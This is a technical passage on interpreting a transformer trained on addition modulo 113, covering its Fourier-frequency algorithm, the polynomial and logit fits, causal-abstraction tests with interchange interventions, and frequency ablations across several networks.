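The linear half of the ReLU passes this on without folding. The extra half turn reverses its sign, so it increases the height of the wave in a + b where a and b are opposite and reduces it where they are close, which makes the height more even. In the main network, the products from heads 0 and 2 are also tallest where a and b are opposite, so they could have the same effect at frequencies 35 and 52.

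This might explain why frequency 31 stands out in the main network's embedding without appearing in W_L. Doubling frequency 41 gives 82, which is equivalent to frequency 31 modulo 113 (113 − 82 = 31). A wave at 31 could enter the neurons of frequency 41 as their second wave and leave as part of the output at 41. The match might be a coincidence, since about one in ten of the other 51 frequencies is double a key frequency. Measuring how strongly the neurons of frequency 41 respond to frequency 31 would show whether it is.

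### Why training aligns the phases

Training pushes a neuron's output phase ψ towards the sum of its input phases, φ1 + φ2, although the network's design doesn't require them to match. An untuned neuron adds about ½ cos(w(a+b-c) + φ1 + φ2 - ψ) to the logits, which equals ½ cos(φ1 + φ2 - ψ) at the right answer. Training raises the logit of the right answer, and the neuron's contribution to that logit is largest when the misalignment φ1 + φ2 - ψ is zero.

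Two analyses from 2026 explain how this happens when the weights start small. He et al. show that each frequency in each neuron develops almost independently. The cosine of a frequency's misalignment sets how fast it grows, and the sine sets how fast its phase turns. Well-aligned frequencies grow faster, and frequencies also grow faster as they get larger, so the one with the best combination of initial size and alignment comes to dominate the neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the Fourier waves from statistics of the training pairs and finds the same alignment in networks with separate weights for the two inputs. In its equations, each of a neuron's three waves, two on the input side and one on the output side, grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, and weight decay eliminates neurons that grow too slowly.

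That second derivation assumes an activation function that is smooth near zero. ReLU has a corner there, so the result does not automatically carry over to the main network. Measurements give more direct evidence. In Gromov's trained networks, the misalignment clustered tightly around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. The phases in the ReLU network of He and colleagues fall on the predicted line.

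### How well the formulas fit the main network

Nanda and colleagues tested the account of the main network in single neurons, in the directions W_L reads, and in the logits.

For each neuron they fitted a degree-2 polynomial of one key frequency, meaning a weighted sum of a constant, the four waves cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b), and products of two of these. Such a polynomial has at most 13 independent terms with which to fit 12,769 activations. It explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6%. The neurons fall into groups by frequency. The group at frequency 14 has 44 neurons, and their columns of W_L contain sizeable waves only at that frequency. Each group therefore reads and writes the same frequency, which the cancellation argument depends on.

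This is good evidence that neurons specialize, but weaker evidence that they multiply waves. For an ideal ReLU neuron that receives two equal waves and no constant, a degree-2 polynomial explains 98.6% of the variance, but the linear half of the ReLU alone accounts for 74.5%, and the wave in a + b for only about 11%. A neuron with a large enough constant added to its input would never clip, so it would score 100% on this test without multiplying the waves at all.

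The directions u_k and v_k are more informative because each combines many neurons, whose unwanted parts can cancel. If the network uses the angle-addition formula, the neuron activations multiplied by u_k should contain cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k a) sin(w_k b) with equal strength and opposite signs. The measured values are close to this prediction.

| Frequency | Strength of cos × cos | Strength of sin × sin | FVE of cos(w_k(a+b)) | FVE of sin(w_k(a+b)) |
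|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | -43.6 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7 | -43.6 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | -44.8 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | -68.5 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | -65.5 | 97.4% | 98.2% |

The last column comes from the directions v_k. Along these directions, the strengths of the two products in the sine formula differ by at most 0.1 at every frequency. The largest mismatch in the table, at frequency 52, produces a wave in a - b with 4% of the height of the wanted wave, or under 0.2% of its variance. So the 2% to 7% that the fits miss lies almost entirely in other waves. In the four networks with other random starts, the values ranged from 92.7% to 99.3%.

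Nanda and colleagues fitted all the output logits with the formula Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b-c)), which has one adjustable number, α_k, for each of the five key frequencies. The formula explained 95% of the variance. This is the most convincing of the three fits because five numbers leave very little room to adapt the formula to the data.

### What the fits leave open

FVE is not very sensitive to variation in wave height, so a value of 95% does not prove that the heights are constant. If the height of a wave followed |cos(w(a-b)/2)| exactly, a wave of constant height would still explain 8/π², or 81%, of its variance. A value of 95% rules out that exact form, but the heights could still vary with a standard deviation of 23% of their mean.

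The same benchmark shows that the explanation is incomplete. ReLU neurons that received only sums of waves at one frequency would reach 81% in the directions u_k and v_k, but the network reaches 93% at frequency 14 and 96% at frequency 42. Neither frequency has a head that supplies products, and the embedding has no strong wave at double either one, so something else must be evening out the heights. The constants that the neurons add to their inputs may be the cause, because they change where the clipping starts, but the fits cannot confirm this.

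FVE is also an average over the whole table, so the formula could explain 95% of the variance even if the logits for one pair in twenty followed an entirely different rule. Interventions can test whether the answers depend on the fitted part. For example, Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons with their polynomials and found that this did almost no harm.

That replacement covered the 433 well-fitted neurons and left the other 79, about 15% of the layer, running as before, so its success doesn't show that those 79 are idle. A neuron may miss the 85% mark, for example, because it mixes two key frequencies, fires so rarely that its output is a series of sharp peaks, or still holds remnants of memorized answers. The count of 433 doesn't show which of these reasons applies. In a later comment on the post by Nanda and Lieberum, Nanda conceded that even this network has "some details we didn't fully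 understand".

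## The algorithm written as a causal model

A researcher needs a causal model and an alignment to predict how changing one of a network's internal quantities will change its output. The causal model is a version of the algorithm that gives a definite output after any such change. The alignment specifies where each quantity is located in the network.

### Variables, functions and network parts

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a variable's function and fixes the variable at a chosen value. Variables that depend on it still get their values from their own functions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use this framework to compare neural networks with simpler algorithms. A network is itself a causal model with a variable for every activation,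 so the comparison is between a detailed causal model and a simple one.

The Fourier multiplication algorithm fits this form directly. In the table, k is one of the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and h_k is the height of wave k in the logits.

| Variable | Function | Aligned part of the main network |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | Set by the input | The first two symbols |
| A_k, B_k | The cosine and sine of the angle w_k a for A_k, and of the angle w_k b for B_k | Directions in the embeddings of a and b |
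| S_k | (cos w_k(a+b), sin w_k(a+b)), from A_k and B_k by the angle-addition formulas | Neuron activations along u_k and v_k |
| L_c, one for each answer c | Σ_k h_k [cos(w_k c) cos(w_k(a+b)) + sin(w_k c) sin(w_k(a+b))], with both waves in a+b taken from S_k | The logit for c |
| Answer | The c with the largest L_c | The network's prediction |

An alignment also needs a rule that translates the network's numbers into values of the variable. At frequency 14, the activations along u_14 are about 44 times cos(w_14(a+b)), so the rule divides by 44. The fit is not perfect, so the result doesn't land exactly on the circle. Geiger and colleagues handle this by defining whatever numbers the aligned part holds on an input to count as the value that the causal model's variable has on that input. The pairs (8, 0) and (4, 4) may leave slightly different numbers in the network, but both sets count as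 the same value of S_14. If two inputs with different sums left identical numbers in the aligned part, the alignment would fail, because one network state would need two translations.

The aligned parts must not overlap. In the main network this is a reasonable assumption for the five S_k, because each group of well-fitted neurons reads and writes a single frequency. The directions for frequencies 35 and 14, for example, draw mostly on different neurons, so a researcher can change one pair of numbers with little effect on the others. As part of the hypothesis, the causal model ignores the remainder, which is everything that no variable covers, including most of what the 79 poorly fitted neurons do.

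### When a causal model is faithful

A simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one when it summarizes the detailed model correctly, including how it responds to interventions. There are two ways to find the result of an intervention on an aligned part of the network. One is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome into the terms of the causal model. The other is to translate the intervention, apply it to the causal model and run that. The causal model is faithful if both methods always give the same result.

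*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the same relation to answer an older philosophical question: what does it take for a physical system to implement an algorithm? Early answers required only a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states under which the steps correspond. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too easy to satisfy. Causal abstraction is stricter because the correspondence must still hold when someone intervenes to change a state.

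Researchers usually choose the new value with an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. They run the network on a source input, copy the value of the aligned part, and paste it in while running the network on a base input. They then do the same in the causal model and compare the two outputs. For example, the base could be (100, 30), whose sum is 17, and the source (20, 5), whose sum is 25. Copying all five S_k from the source changes the causal model's answer to 25. The network should also answer 25, although its input is still 100 and 30.

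Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this measure to evaluate proposed causal models. Modular addition has about 163 million pairs of base and source inputs (12,769 × 12,769), so a computer could run every swap of a single variable. The accuracy depends on which swaps the researcher includes. For example, if the base and the source are always the same input, pasting changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

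### Variables spread over many neurons

No single neuron holds S_14. Its two numbers are weighted sums over a whole group of neurons, so pasting in one neuron's value would change S_14 only partly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem in a tiny network that decides whether two inputs p and q are both 1. Its two hidden values are the input pair turned by 20 degrees:

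h1 = 0.94p - 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network outputs "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, and this is correct for all four inputs. The obvious causal model stores p and q separately and checks that both are 1.

Suppose a researcher aligns p with h1, takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copies h1 from the source to the base. In the causal model, p becomes 1 and the output becomes "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 gives "false". The mismatch comes from the alignment, not the causal model, because the network represents p along a direction that matches neither neuron. If the researcher turns the hidden pair back by 20 degrees, replaces the first coordinate with the source's, and then restores the rotation, the network outputs "true".

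Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses how many dimensions a variable may occupy and starts from some rotation of the neuron activations. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights frozen, so that swaps between many base and source pairs produce the outputs the causal model predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on networks that judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With the causal model that first compares the objects within each pair, the learned rotation reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in a layer of 16 neurons. The best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%.

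In the main network, the weights reveal the directions, since W_L reads the neurons through u_k and v_k. A search for the directions would still be a useful independent check, because it uses only the causal model and the network's responses to swaps. Finding the same ten directions would support the alignment. A search could also look for S_k at points where no weight matrix reveals the directions.

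A high score from such a search can be misleading. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random layer contains some direction that happens to have the desired effect. A search over 512 neurons therefore also needs to be tested on an untrained network.

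The second problem came up in BERT, a language model that had been further trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. One subspace behaved perfectly as the variable "this word implies that word". A second rotation then split it into two parts, each holding the identity of one word. The subspace therefore stored the two words' identities, and later layers presumably computed the relation between them.

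The same mistake is possible with modular addition. A set of directions that stores a and b separately would pass every test that swaps a + b, because copying both numbers also copies their sum. A researcher could rule this out by looking for a smaller part that carries a alone. Pasting such a part from a source (a', b') into a base (a, b) would make the network answer a' + b. If the neurons hold only the five S_k, no such part exists along the ten directions. The close fits of waves in a + b along those directions also suggest that there is no such part.

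### Four levels of detail

The same algorithm can be written as a causal model with very few variables or with hundreds. Each more detailed version adds a claim that needs its own evidence.

| Causal model | Variables between inputs and logits | Would a lookup table pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum model | One: a + b mod 113 | Yes |
| Frequency model | Five: S_k for each key frequency | Only a table that stores all ten numbers for every pair |
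| Product model | Twenty products of waves, computed from A_k and B_k | No, if the swaps include A_k and B_k |
| Neuron model | 512: one per neuron, each with its own formula | No |

In the sum model, the network computes the remainder of a + b somewhere and bases its answer on it. This claim is weak because even a table of 12,769 stored answers satisfies it. The entry the table returns is the sum, and changing that entry changes the answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that any input-output behaviour is a causal model with two variables, an input and an output. A third variable that equals the correct output adds only a claim about where in the network that variable is.

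The sum model also doesn't require the network to use waves. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) describes the space of all functions that depend only on the sum and average to zero, which has 112 dimensions when the modulus is 113. Waves span this space, and so do indicators that are each on for one possible sum and off for the rest, shifted to average to zero. A network with one indicator per sum would pass the same tests that swap a + b as a network with waves.

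The frequency model adds the claim that the network holds the sum in five separate copies, one at each key frequency. Because 113 is prime, the point S_k at any one key frequency determines the sum. Each copy adds its own wave to the logits, regardless of what the other four contain. The frequency model therefore makes far more predictions than the sum model. Each of the five points has 113 possible positions, which gives 113⁵ combinations, about 18 billion, and ordinary inputs produce only 113 of them.

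A table of answers has no such copies to swap. But a table that stored the ten numbers of the five S_k for every pair of inputs would pass the swap test, because the frequency model does not specify how the network gets S_k from a and b.

In the product model, the network forms four products at each key frequency, each the cosine or sine of a's angle times the cosine or sine of b's angle, and then adds or subtracts them in pairs. Changing one product should therefore change only its own term. For 100 + 30 at frequency 14, the cosine of the summed angle is 0.159 + 0.627 = 0.786. If a researcher replaces the product of the two cosines, 0.159, with its value for the pair (0, 0), which is 1, the total becomes 1.627. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the model predicts a wave 1.74 times its normal height, with its peak at 20.8 degrees instead of 38.2.

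Interventions on the inputs of the products are harder to represent in a table. A researcher could set the first number's frequency-14 wave to that of 100 and its other four waves to those of some other number. The formulas still produce logits for this mixture, but a table indexed by pairs of numbers has no row for it.

The evidence for the product model is weaker than it looks. Nanda and colleagues measured nearly equal and opposite strengths for the cosine and sine products, which fits the angle-addition formula. But any wave in a + b splits into these two products in this way, however the network made it. In the clipping account from the previous section, the network produces the wave by folding a sum of two waves, without forming four separate products. Such a network satisfies the frequency model but may fail the product model.

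The neuron model has a variable for every neuron. If it used each neuron's exact weights and clipping rule, it would be the network itself, faithful by definition but no easier to understand. It becomes a hypothesis only when simpler formulas replace the exact ones. Nanda and colleagues fitted polynomials that can serve as these formulas, but 79 neurons were fitted poorly, and the model has no simple formula for them. This gap doesn't count against the frequency model, which requires only that the neurons' combined output be correct.

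### A prediction from swapping one frequency

Swapping all five S_k tests only the sum model. The frequency model also predicts what happens when the researcher swaps only some of them. In the following example, all five waves have equal height. The base is again 100 + 30 and the source is a pair whose sum is larger by 8, such as (20, 5), but the researcher replaces only S_35. The logits follow from the formula, since four waves still peak at 17 and the fifth now peaks at 25. The last column shows the logits after the researcher sets S_35 to zero.

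| Answer | Distance from the true sum | No intervention | S_35 from a sum larger by 8 | S_35 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 5.00 | 3.01 | 4.00 |
| 25 | +8 | 1.40 | 3.39 | 2.39 |
| 9 | -8 | 1.40 | 3.35 | 2.39 |
| 41 | +24 | 1.65 | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| 106 | -24 | 1.65 | 3.41 | 2.56 |

The true sum loses about two points and the answer 25 gains two, so their order reverses. The effect is large for one frequency out of five because frequency 35 places numbers that differ by 8 almost opposite each other on its circle.

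Even so, the network should not answer 25. The answer 41 has the highest logit because it is close to a peak of four of the waves. Measured in steps of 1/113 of a turn, it is three steps from the peak at frequency 14, nine steps from the peak at frequency 42, five from the peak at frequency 52, and five from the new peak at frequency 35. Only the wave at frequency 41 counts against it. A researcher who expected the network to give the source's answer would wrongly record a failure.

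Setting S_35 to zero instead leaves the answer at 17 but shrinks its lead. The true sum still has a logit of 4, which is 1.44 above the next-highest logits. Zero is also the average of S_35 over all inputs, because every sum occurs equally often and cosine and sine waves average to zero over a full cycle. Zero ablation and mean ablation are therefore the same operation in the causal model. They can differ in the network, where the activations along u_35 may include a constant.

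No input makes S_35 zero, because cos² + sin² = 1 keeps it on its circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that interchange interventions use only values that actual inputs produce, so the copied S_35 is a value that later parts of the network normally receive. The combination of values is still new, because no ordinary input puts four frequencies at 17 and the fifth at 25.

The swap is also a more informative test than the removal. Almost any theory in which frequency 35 matters predicts that removing it will do some harm. For the swap, the causal model predicts which wrong answer will score highest and by how much, and a network that used frequency 35 for something else would be unlikely to match that prediction.

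Comparing only the final answers is still a lenient test. A researcher could paste 112 other values into S_35, but by the same formula, only 34 of them change the highest-scoring answer in this equal-height example. A network that ignored S_35 completely would keep answering 17 and agree with the causal model on the other 78, for an interchange intervention accuracy of 70%. Comparing all 113 logits after each swap would immediately reveal that the network ignores S_35.

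The predicted ranking also depends on the heights. With the heights that Nanda and colleagues measured in the main network, the swap by 8 leaves the true sum at about 178 and the sum plus 8 at about 162, so these two don't change places. The answer that is too large by 24 still comes first, at about 192. A researcher should therefore compute the predictions from the measured heights before running the swap.

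### What researchers have tested

Nanda and colleagues didn't present their algorithm as a causal model, and they tested it with fits and ablations. None of their four lines of evidence involves copying an internal value from one input to another. In some checks, they replaced a neuron's activation with the value of its fitted polynomial on the same input, which resembles an interchange intervention whose source and base are identical. This can show that the polynomial is accurate enough to replace the neuron. But because the sum never changes, it can't show whether inserting the value for a different sum would change the network's answer to match.

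A single query of one preprint archive on 4 December 2026 found no paper that writes the grokked network's algorithm formally as a causal model with an alignment. The query may have missed such a paper, and it did not cover forum posts.

Recent work that uses both kinds of method tends to use them on different tasks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) studies networks that learn to compare two numbers as well as do modular addition. For the comparison, it states a causal model in which two inputs determine one output, and finds a single direction that carries one of the inputs. Swaps along that direction succeed 96% of the time. For modular addition, it measures how much of the activations' variance falls at each frequency. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) checks networks trained on addition modulo 31 by keeping or removing frequencies and by fitting waves in a + b - c to the logits, much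 as Nanda and colleagues did.

The closest match the search found is *Arithmetic in the Wild*, in which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied distributed alignment search to the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it answered questions such as which month comes six months after August. Their causal model has variables for the starting month, the offset and the resulting month, but contains no waves. They studied Llama's periodic features separately, by setting those features to the values for a different sum.

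## Ablations in the Fourier basis of the trained network

Nanda and colleagues used ablations to check whether the trained main network's answers depend on the parts their formulas describe. The table lists the ablations by where they act, from the attention heads to the logits. For comparison, uniform guessing has a loss of 4.73.

| Edit | Loss | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10^-7 | |
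| Compute attention weights with a straight line instead of a sigmoid | 2.12 × 10^-7 | Attention weights are close to sums of waves |
| Replace 433 neurons by their polynomials | 2.48 × 10^-7 | These neurons need only one frequency each |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at key frequencies in the neurons | 5.54 × 10^-8 | The logits need only these waves |
| Keep only the ten directions u_k and v_k in the activations | 1.19 × 10^-7 | Ten numbers are enough |
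| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 | The ten numbers are necessary |
| Keep only the key-frequency components of the logits | 7.24 × 10^-8 | Five frequencies are enough |
| Replace the logits by Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b-c)) | 4.7 × 10^-8 | Five waves of constant height are enough |

Nanda and colleagues also removed the 56 frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it.

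### Why removing parts can lower the loss

The right answer's lead over a wrong answer is the difference between their logits. When the leads are large, the loss is close to the sum of e^(-lead) over the wrong answers. If there were only one wrong answer, a loss of 2.41 × 10^-7 would correspond to a lead of 15.2, and a loss of 7.24 × 10^-8 to a lead of 16.4. The 70% reduction in loss therefore corresponds to increasing a lead of about 15 by 1.2.

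Noise can explain a gain of this size. Suppose some component of the logits raises the lead by two points on half the pairs and lowers it by two on the other half. The average lead stays the same, but the average loss is (e² + e^-2)/2 ≈ 3.8 times as high, because nearly all of it comes from the pairs with the smaller lead. Removing the component would undo this increase. The actual loss falls by a factor of 3.3, from 2.41 × 10^-7 to 7.24 × 10^-8. Training presumably leaves such noise in place because a loss this small produces almost no gradient.

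The heights of the five waves also account for the lowest loss in the table. They are consistent with the network's loss only if the waves over the answers have unit length, as *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) defines them in a study of the same network. On that scale, the right answer scores 17.6 points higher than the two highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 22, so the formula should have a loss of about 5 × 10^-8, close to the measured 4.7 × 10^-8.

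A lower loss is good evidence that the removed parts are mostly noise, but it reflects only the net effect of removing them. They could also include something useful, if its benefit was smaller than the harm from the noise.

### What each edit tests

Ablating the logits edits the output after the network has finished computing, so it tests only the form of the output function. Any network whose logits are a sum of waves in a + b - c would pass, regardless of how its neurons compute them.

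The neuron and direction ablations edit activations inside the network, but only one matrix, W_L, separates the neurons from the logits. Removing the same waves from every neuron and then multiplying by W_L gives the same logits as multiplying first and removing the waves afterwards. Keeping only the waves in a + b in the neurons is therefore close to editing the output. The result is still informative about the neurons, because the wave in a + b accounts for only about 11% of an ideal ReLU neuron's variance. The edit discards most of the variance in such neurons, yet the loss falls.

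The direction ablations mostly confirm what was already clear from the weights. Keeping only the ten directions leaves the waves that W_L reads unchanged. It removes only activity that reaches the logits through the rest of W_L, which has under 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Removing the ten directions leaves only that remainder, so a high loss was to be expected. The ablations also show that the remainder does nothing useful even when multiplied by large activations.

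Edits that keep only waves in a + b can also add information that the network lacks. These waves have the same value for all 113 pairs with the same sum, so the edit gives those pairs the same logits, based on their average. Suppose a lookup table stores only the training pairs, 30% of the total, and gives the right answer a lead of 20 on those pairs and equal logits to all answers on the rest. After the edit at the five key frequencies, the right answer would come first on every pair, including the unseen ones, although the table cannot add. Accuracy would therefore be misleading, but the loss would still be high, at about 4.2, because the right answer would lead by only about 0.25. Averaging a lookup table in this way could not produce a loss near 10^-8.

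An edit tests more of the computation when a nonlinear step follows it. In the table, this is true only of the straight-line attention weights, because the neurons clip the altered signal afterwards. The small change in loss shows that the neurons work with the simplified input.

When Nanda and colleagues set the skip connection around the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 19.1, even though this connection holds no information about a or b at the equals sign, because it carries the same vector there for every input. That vector adds a constant to each neuron's input, which affects where the neuron starts to clip. Replacing the vector with its average would not have changed the loss.

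*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports a similar problem in networks without attention, trained on addition modulo 31. After training with AdamW, 20 to 50 neurons were active on every input and added a constant offset to all the logits. Zeroing these neurons seemed to have large effects, but replacing their activations with their averages changed accuracy by at most 0.003.

### Necessity, sufficiency and mechanism

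The ablations support claims about necessity, sufficiency, and mechanism to different degrees. A component is necessary if removing it harms the network, and sufficient if the network does well with that component alone. The mechanism is how the network produces the component.

The network cannot answer correctly without the five key frequencies, but removing any one of them only raises its very low loss, because the other four waves still peak together at the right answer. Without frequency 35, for example, the measured heights give the right answer a lead of 9.0 and a loss of about 2.5 × 10^-4. This is a thousand times the network's own loss but still far below the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

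He et al. found the same gradual effect in an idealized two-layer network whose weights they set by formula. Its loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 7.41 × 10^-15 with all of them. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another, also tolerate the loss of single frequencies, and that their performance drops drastically only as more are removed. The formula predicts this pattern for accuracy in both recurrent networks and the transformer, so the pattern need not mean that recurrent networks store the sum more redundantly.

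There is strong evidence that the key frequencies are sufficient in the main network, since several different ways of keeping only those frequencies leave the loss lower than it was before the edit. The evidence about mechanism is weaker, because a polynomial can replace a neuron whatever operation produced the neuron's activations. These edits therefore cannot distinguish a network that multiplies waves from one that clips their sums.

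Fuentes and colleagues loaded the published weights of the main network and reproduced its 100% accuracy and its loss of 2.41 × 10^-7 on all 12,769 pairs. They then replaced each number's embedding with its component at one key frequency, which places the number on a circle, and calculated how the two values that W_L reads at that frequency change when one input moves slightly in the plane of its circle.

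If the neurons multiplied the two inputs as complex numbers, which adds their angles, moving an input around a tiny circle would move the output around another circle. In the main network, the output typically traced an ellipse, with a median ratio of long to short axis between 1.9 and 2.6, depending on the frequency. At frequency 42, the direction of travel reversed at 21% of the points tested. Most of these points are not among the 113 that real inputs occupy, so the result doesn't contradict the algorithm. The neurons add angles correctly for the inputs that occur in the task, but the result shows that they don't compute complex multiplication at every point in the plane.

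### Other random starts and another team's network

Nanda and colleagues repeated the logit ablations on the four networks with other random starting weights.

| Network | Key frequencies | Loss | Key frequencies removed | All others removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10^-7 | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10^-8 |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10^-7 | 11 | 6.2 × 10^-8 |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10^-7 | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10^-8 |
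| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10^-7 | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10^-8 |

The losses in the fourth column are all above 4.73, but the leftover logits need not systematically favour wrong answers. Logits that vary at random also push the loss above 4.73, because cross-entropy loss penalizes unfounded confidence. Network 2 has the fewest key frequencies and the tallest waves, so its leftover logits may simply be larger.

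Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found much the same result for addition in the ablations they report in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, where uniform guessing gives a loss of 4.57. They split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and the residual left after subtracting all the frequencies. The table shows the loss when they kept only some of these parts.

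| Parts kept | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.01 × 10^-7 | 1.34 × 10^-7 |
| Key frequencies | 4.99 × 10^-8 | 0.714 |
| Key and other frequencies | 4.99 × 10^-8 | 0.558 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 1.02 × 10^-7 | 5.35 × 10^-6 |
| Other frequencies | 4.58 | 7.74 |
| Residual | 5.39 | 21.8 |

For addition, the noise is in the residual, and removing it accounts for the entire improvement. Removing the other frequencies changes almost nothing, and on their own they do no better than a uniform guess.

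### Subtraction and dependent frequencies

In the algorithm's terms, subtraction is addition with the second angle negated, so its logits should be waves in a - b - c. Furuta and colleagues found similarly sparse embeddings for the two tasks. But the key frequencies are not sufficient for subtraction, where keeping only these frequencies raises the loss from 1.34 × 10^-7 to 0.714. Removing the other frequencies makes the loss 40 times as high, while removing the residual makes it about four million times as high.

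Furuta and colleagues also removed frequencies one at a time. For subtraction they found several non-key frequencies whose removal raises the loss, which they call dependent. They found none for addition. Their threshold is an increase of 10^-9, less than 1% of the network's loss, so a dependent frequency may contribute very little. The 40-fold increase in loss from removing all the non-key frequencies together is better evidence that the non-key frequencies matter.

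The key frequencies remain necessary for subtraction, since the other two parts together have a loss of 21.9. Furuta and colleagues conclude that these networks hold useful information across all frequencies and in the residual, but they do not give an algorithm for it.

The design of their network may contribute. It has no position vectors, so nothing in the input marks which number came first. The network treats a and b differently only in that it gives its answer at the position of b. This is harmless for addition, where order doesn't matter, but subtraction depends on order.

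Furuta and colleagues also froze the inner layers of trained networks and trained a new embedding and output matrix around them. The inner layers of a subtraction network did not transfer even to subtraction, which suggests that those layers depend closely on the embedding they were trained with.

The results of an ablation also depend on the choice of basis. In the multiplication network of *The Discrete-Log Clock*, no neuron has more than 85% of its strength at one ordinary frequency, but 496 of the 512 neurons do when the numbers are ordered by exponent. Keeping only a few ordinary frequencies in such a network would probably destroy its performance.

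### Networks that match the algorithm less well

Nanda and colleagues trained many other networks but mostly published fits for them instead of frequency ablations. The table gives the share of variance that waves at the key frequencies explain in the logits and in the activations along the directions that W_L reads.

| Networks | Number | Test loss | Logits | W_L directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
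| 40% to 90% of pairs in training | 6 | 9.9 × 10^-8 to 5.8 × 10^-7 | 63.9% to 99.0% | 83.3% to 98.9% |
| Two layers | 5 | 9.5 × 10^-7 to 0.065 | 84.0% to 91.8% | 71.9% to 95.2% |
| P = 53 | 5 | 4.0 × 10^-6 to 3.0 × 10^-4 | 88.5% to 98.2% | 90.2% to 98.3% |
| P = 109 | 5 | 1.7 × 10^-7 to 3.0 × 10^-7 | 95.2% to 98.5% | 94.7% to 98.1% |
| Dropout of 0.2 | 3 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 71.3% to 74.2% | 65.0% to 71.4% |
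| Dropout of 0.5 | 3 | below 10^-8 to 0.02 | 86.1% to 89.4% | 85.6% to 88.9% |

Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that generalizes with weight decay uses some variation of the algorithm. This is plausible for most of them, but it rests on resemblance. Accuracy stayed high when they ablated the skip connection around the last MLP in these networks, which supports reading the logits from the neurons but gives no evidence about frequencies.

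The network trained on 80% of the pairs departs most clearly from the algorithm. Its two key frequencies fit the logits poorly, but they explain 94.1% of the variation along the W_L directions. The two waves are therefore close to what the algorithm predicts, and the mismatch comes from something else the network adds to the logits. This network also has the highest loss of the six trained on different shares of the data. Keeping only frequencies 38 and 41 would show whether the rest is noise or a wave missing from the list of key frequencies. If it is noise, the loss should fall, as it did in the main network.

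The networks trained on 40% and 50% of the pairs have a different problem, which is that at least one W_L direction in each must fit badly, although the waves explain over 90% of the logits' variation. The fits along these directions average 83.3% and 85.2%, with standard deviations of 26.1 and 28.2 percentage points. These networks' lists of key frequencies may include a weak wave that does not follow a + b.

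The dropout networks are harder to explain. Those with a dropout of 0.2 have losses of 0.20 or more, so their poor fits may come from too little training. But two of the networks with a dropout of 0.5 have a loss below 10^-8, lower than the main network's, so longer training would hardly help them. The waves still explain only 86.1% and 89.4% of the variation in their logits. Spare copies of the computation remain a possible explanation.

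The dense embeddings of the dropout networks are less of a problem, because addition does not require a sparse embedding. Furuta and colleagues kept a random embedding frozen during training. The network still generalized on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and its output matrix developed a similar Fourier structure.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) trained transformers on addition modulo 113 with most weights restricted to two or three values. The networks generalized late and showed a few key frequencies, but with more noise, and single-frequency polynomials fitted the neurons of the two-valued network less well. Li ran no frequency ablations to test whether the networks depend on those frequencies, and cautions that the evidence doesn't settle which algorithm they learned.

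### Removing waves before the neurons

*Grokking Can Be Steered* removes waves from the weights that lead into the first layer of neurons, so the network computes its answer from the altered input. It also compares the strongest frequencies with randomly chosen ones. A modulus of 31 gives only 15 frequencies. The table shows average accuracy on unseen pairs for five networks trained with ordinary backpropagation.

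| Number of frequencies | Keep the strongest | Keep random ones | Remove the strongest | Remove random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 44% | 83% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 6% | 44% |
| 12 | 100% | 90% | 2% | 13% |

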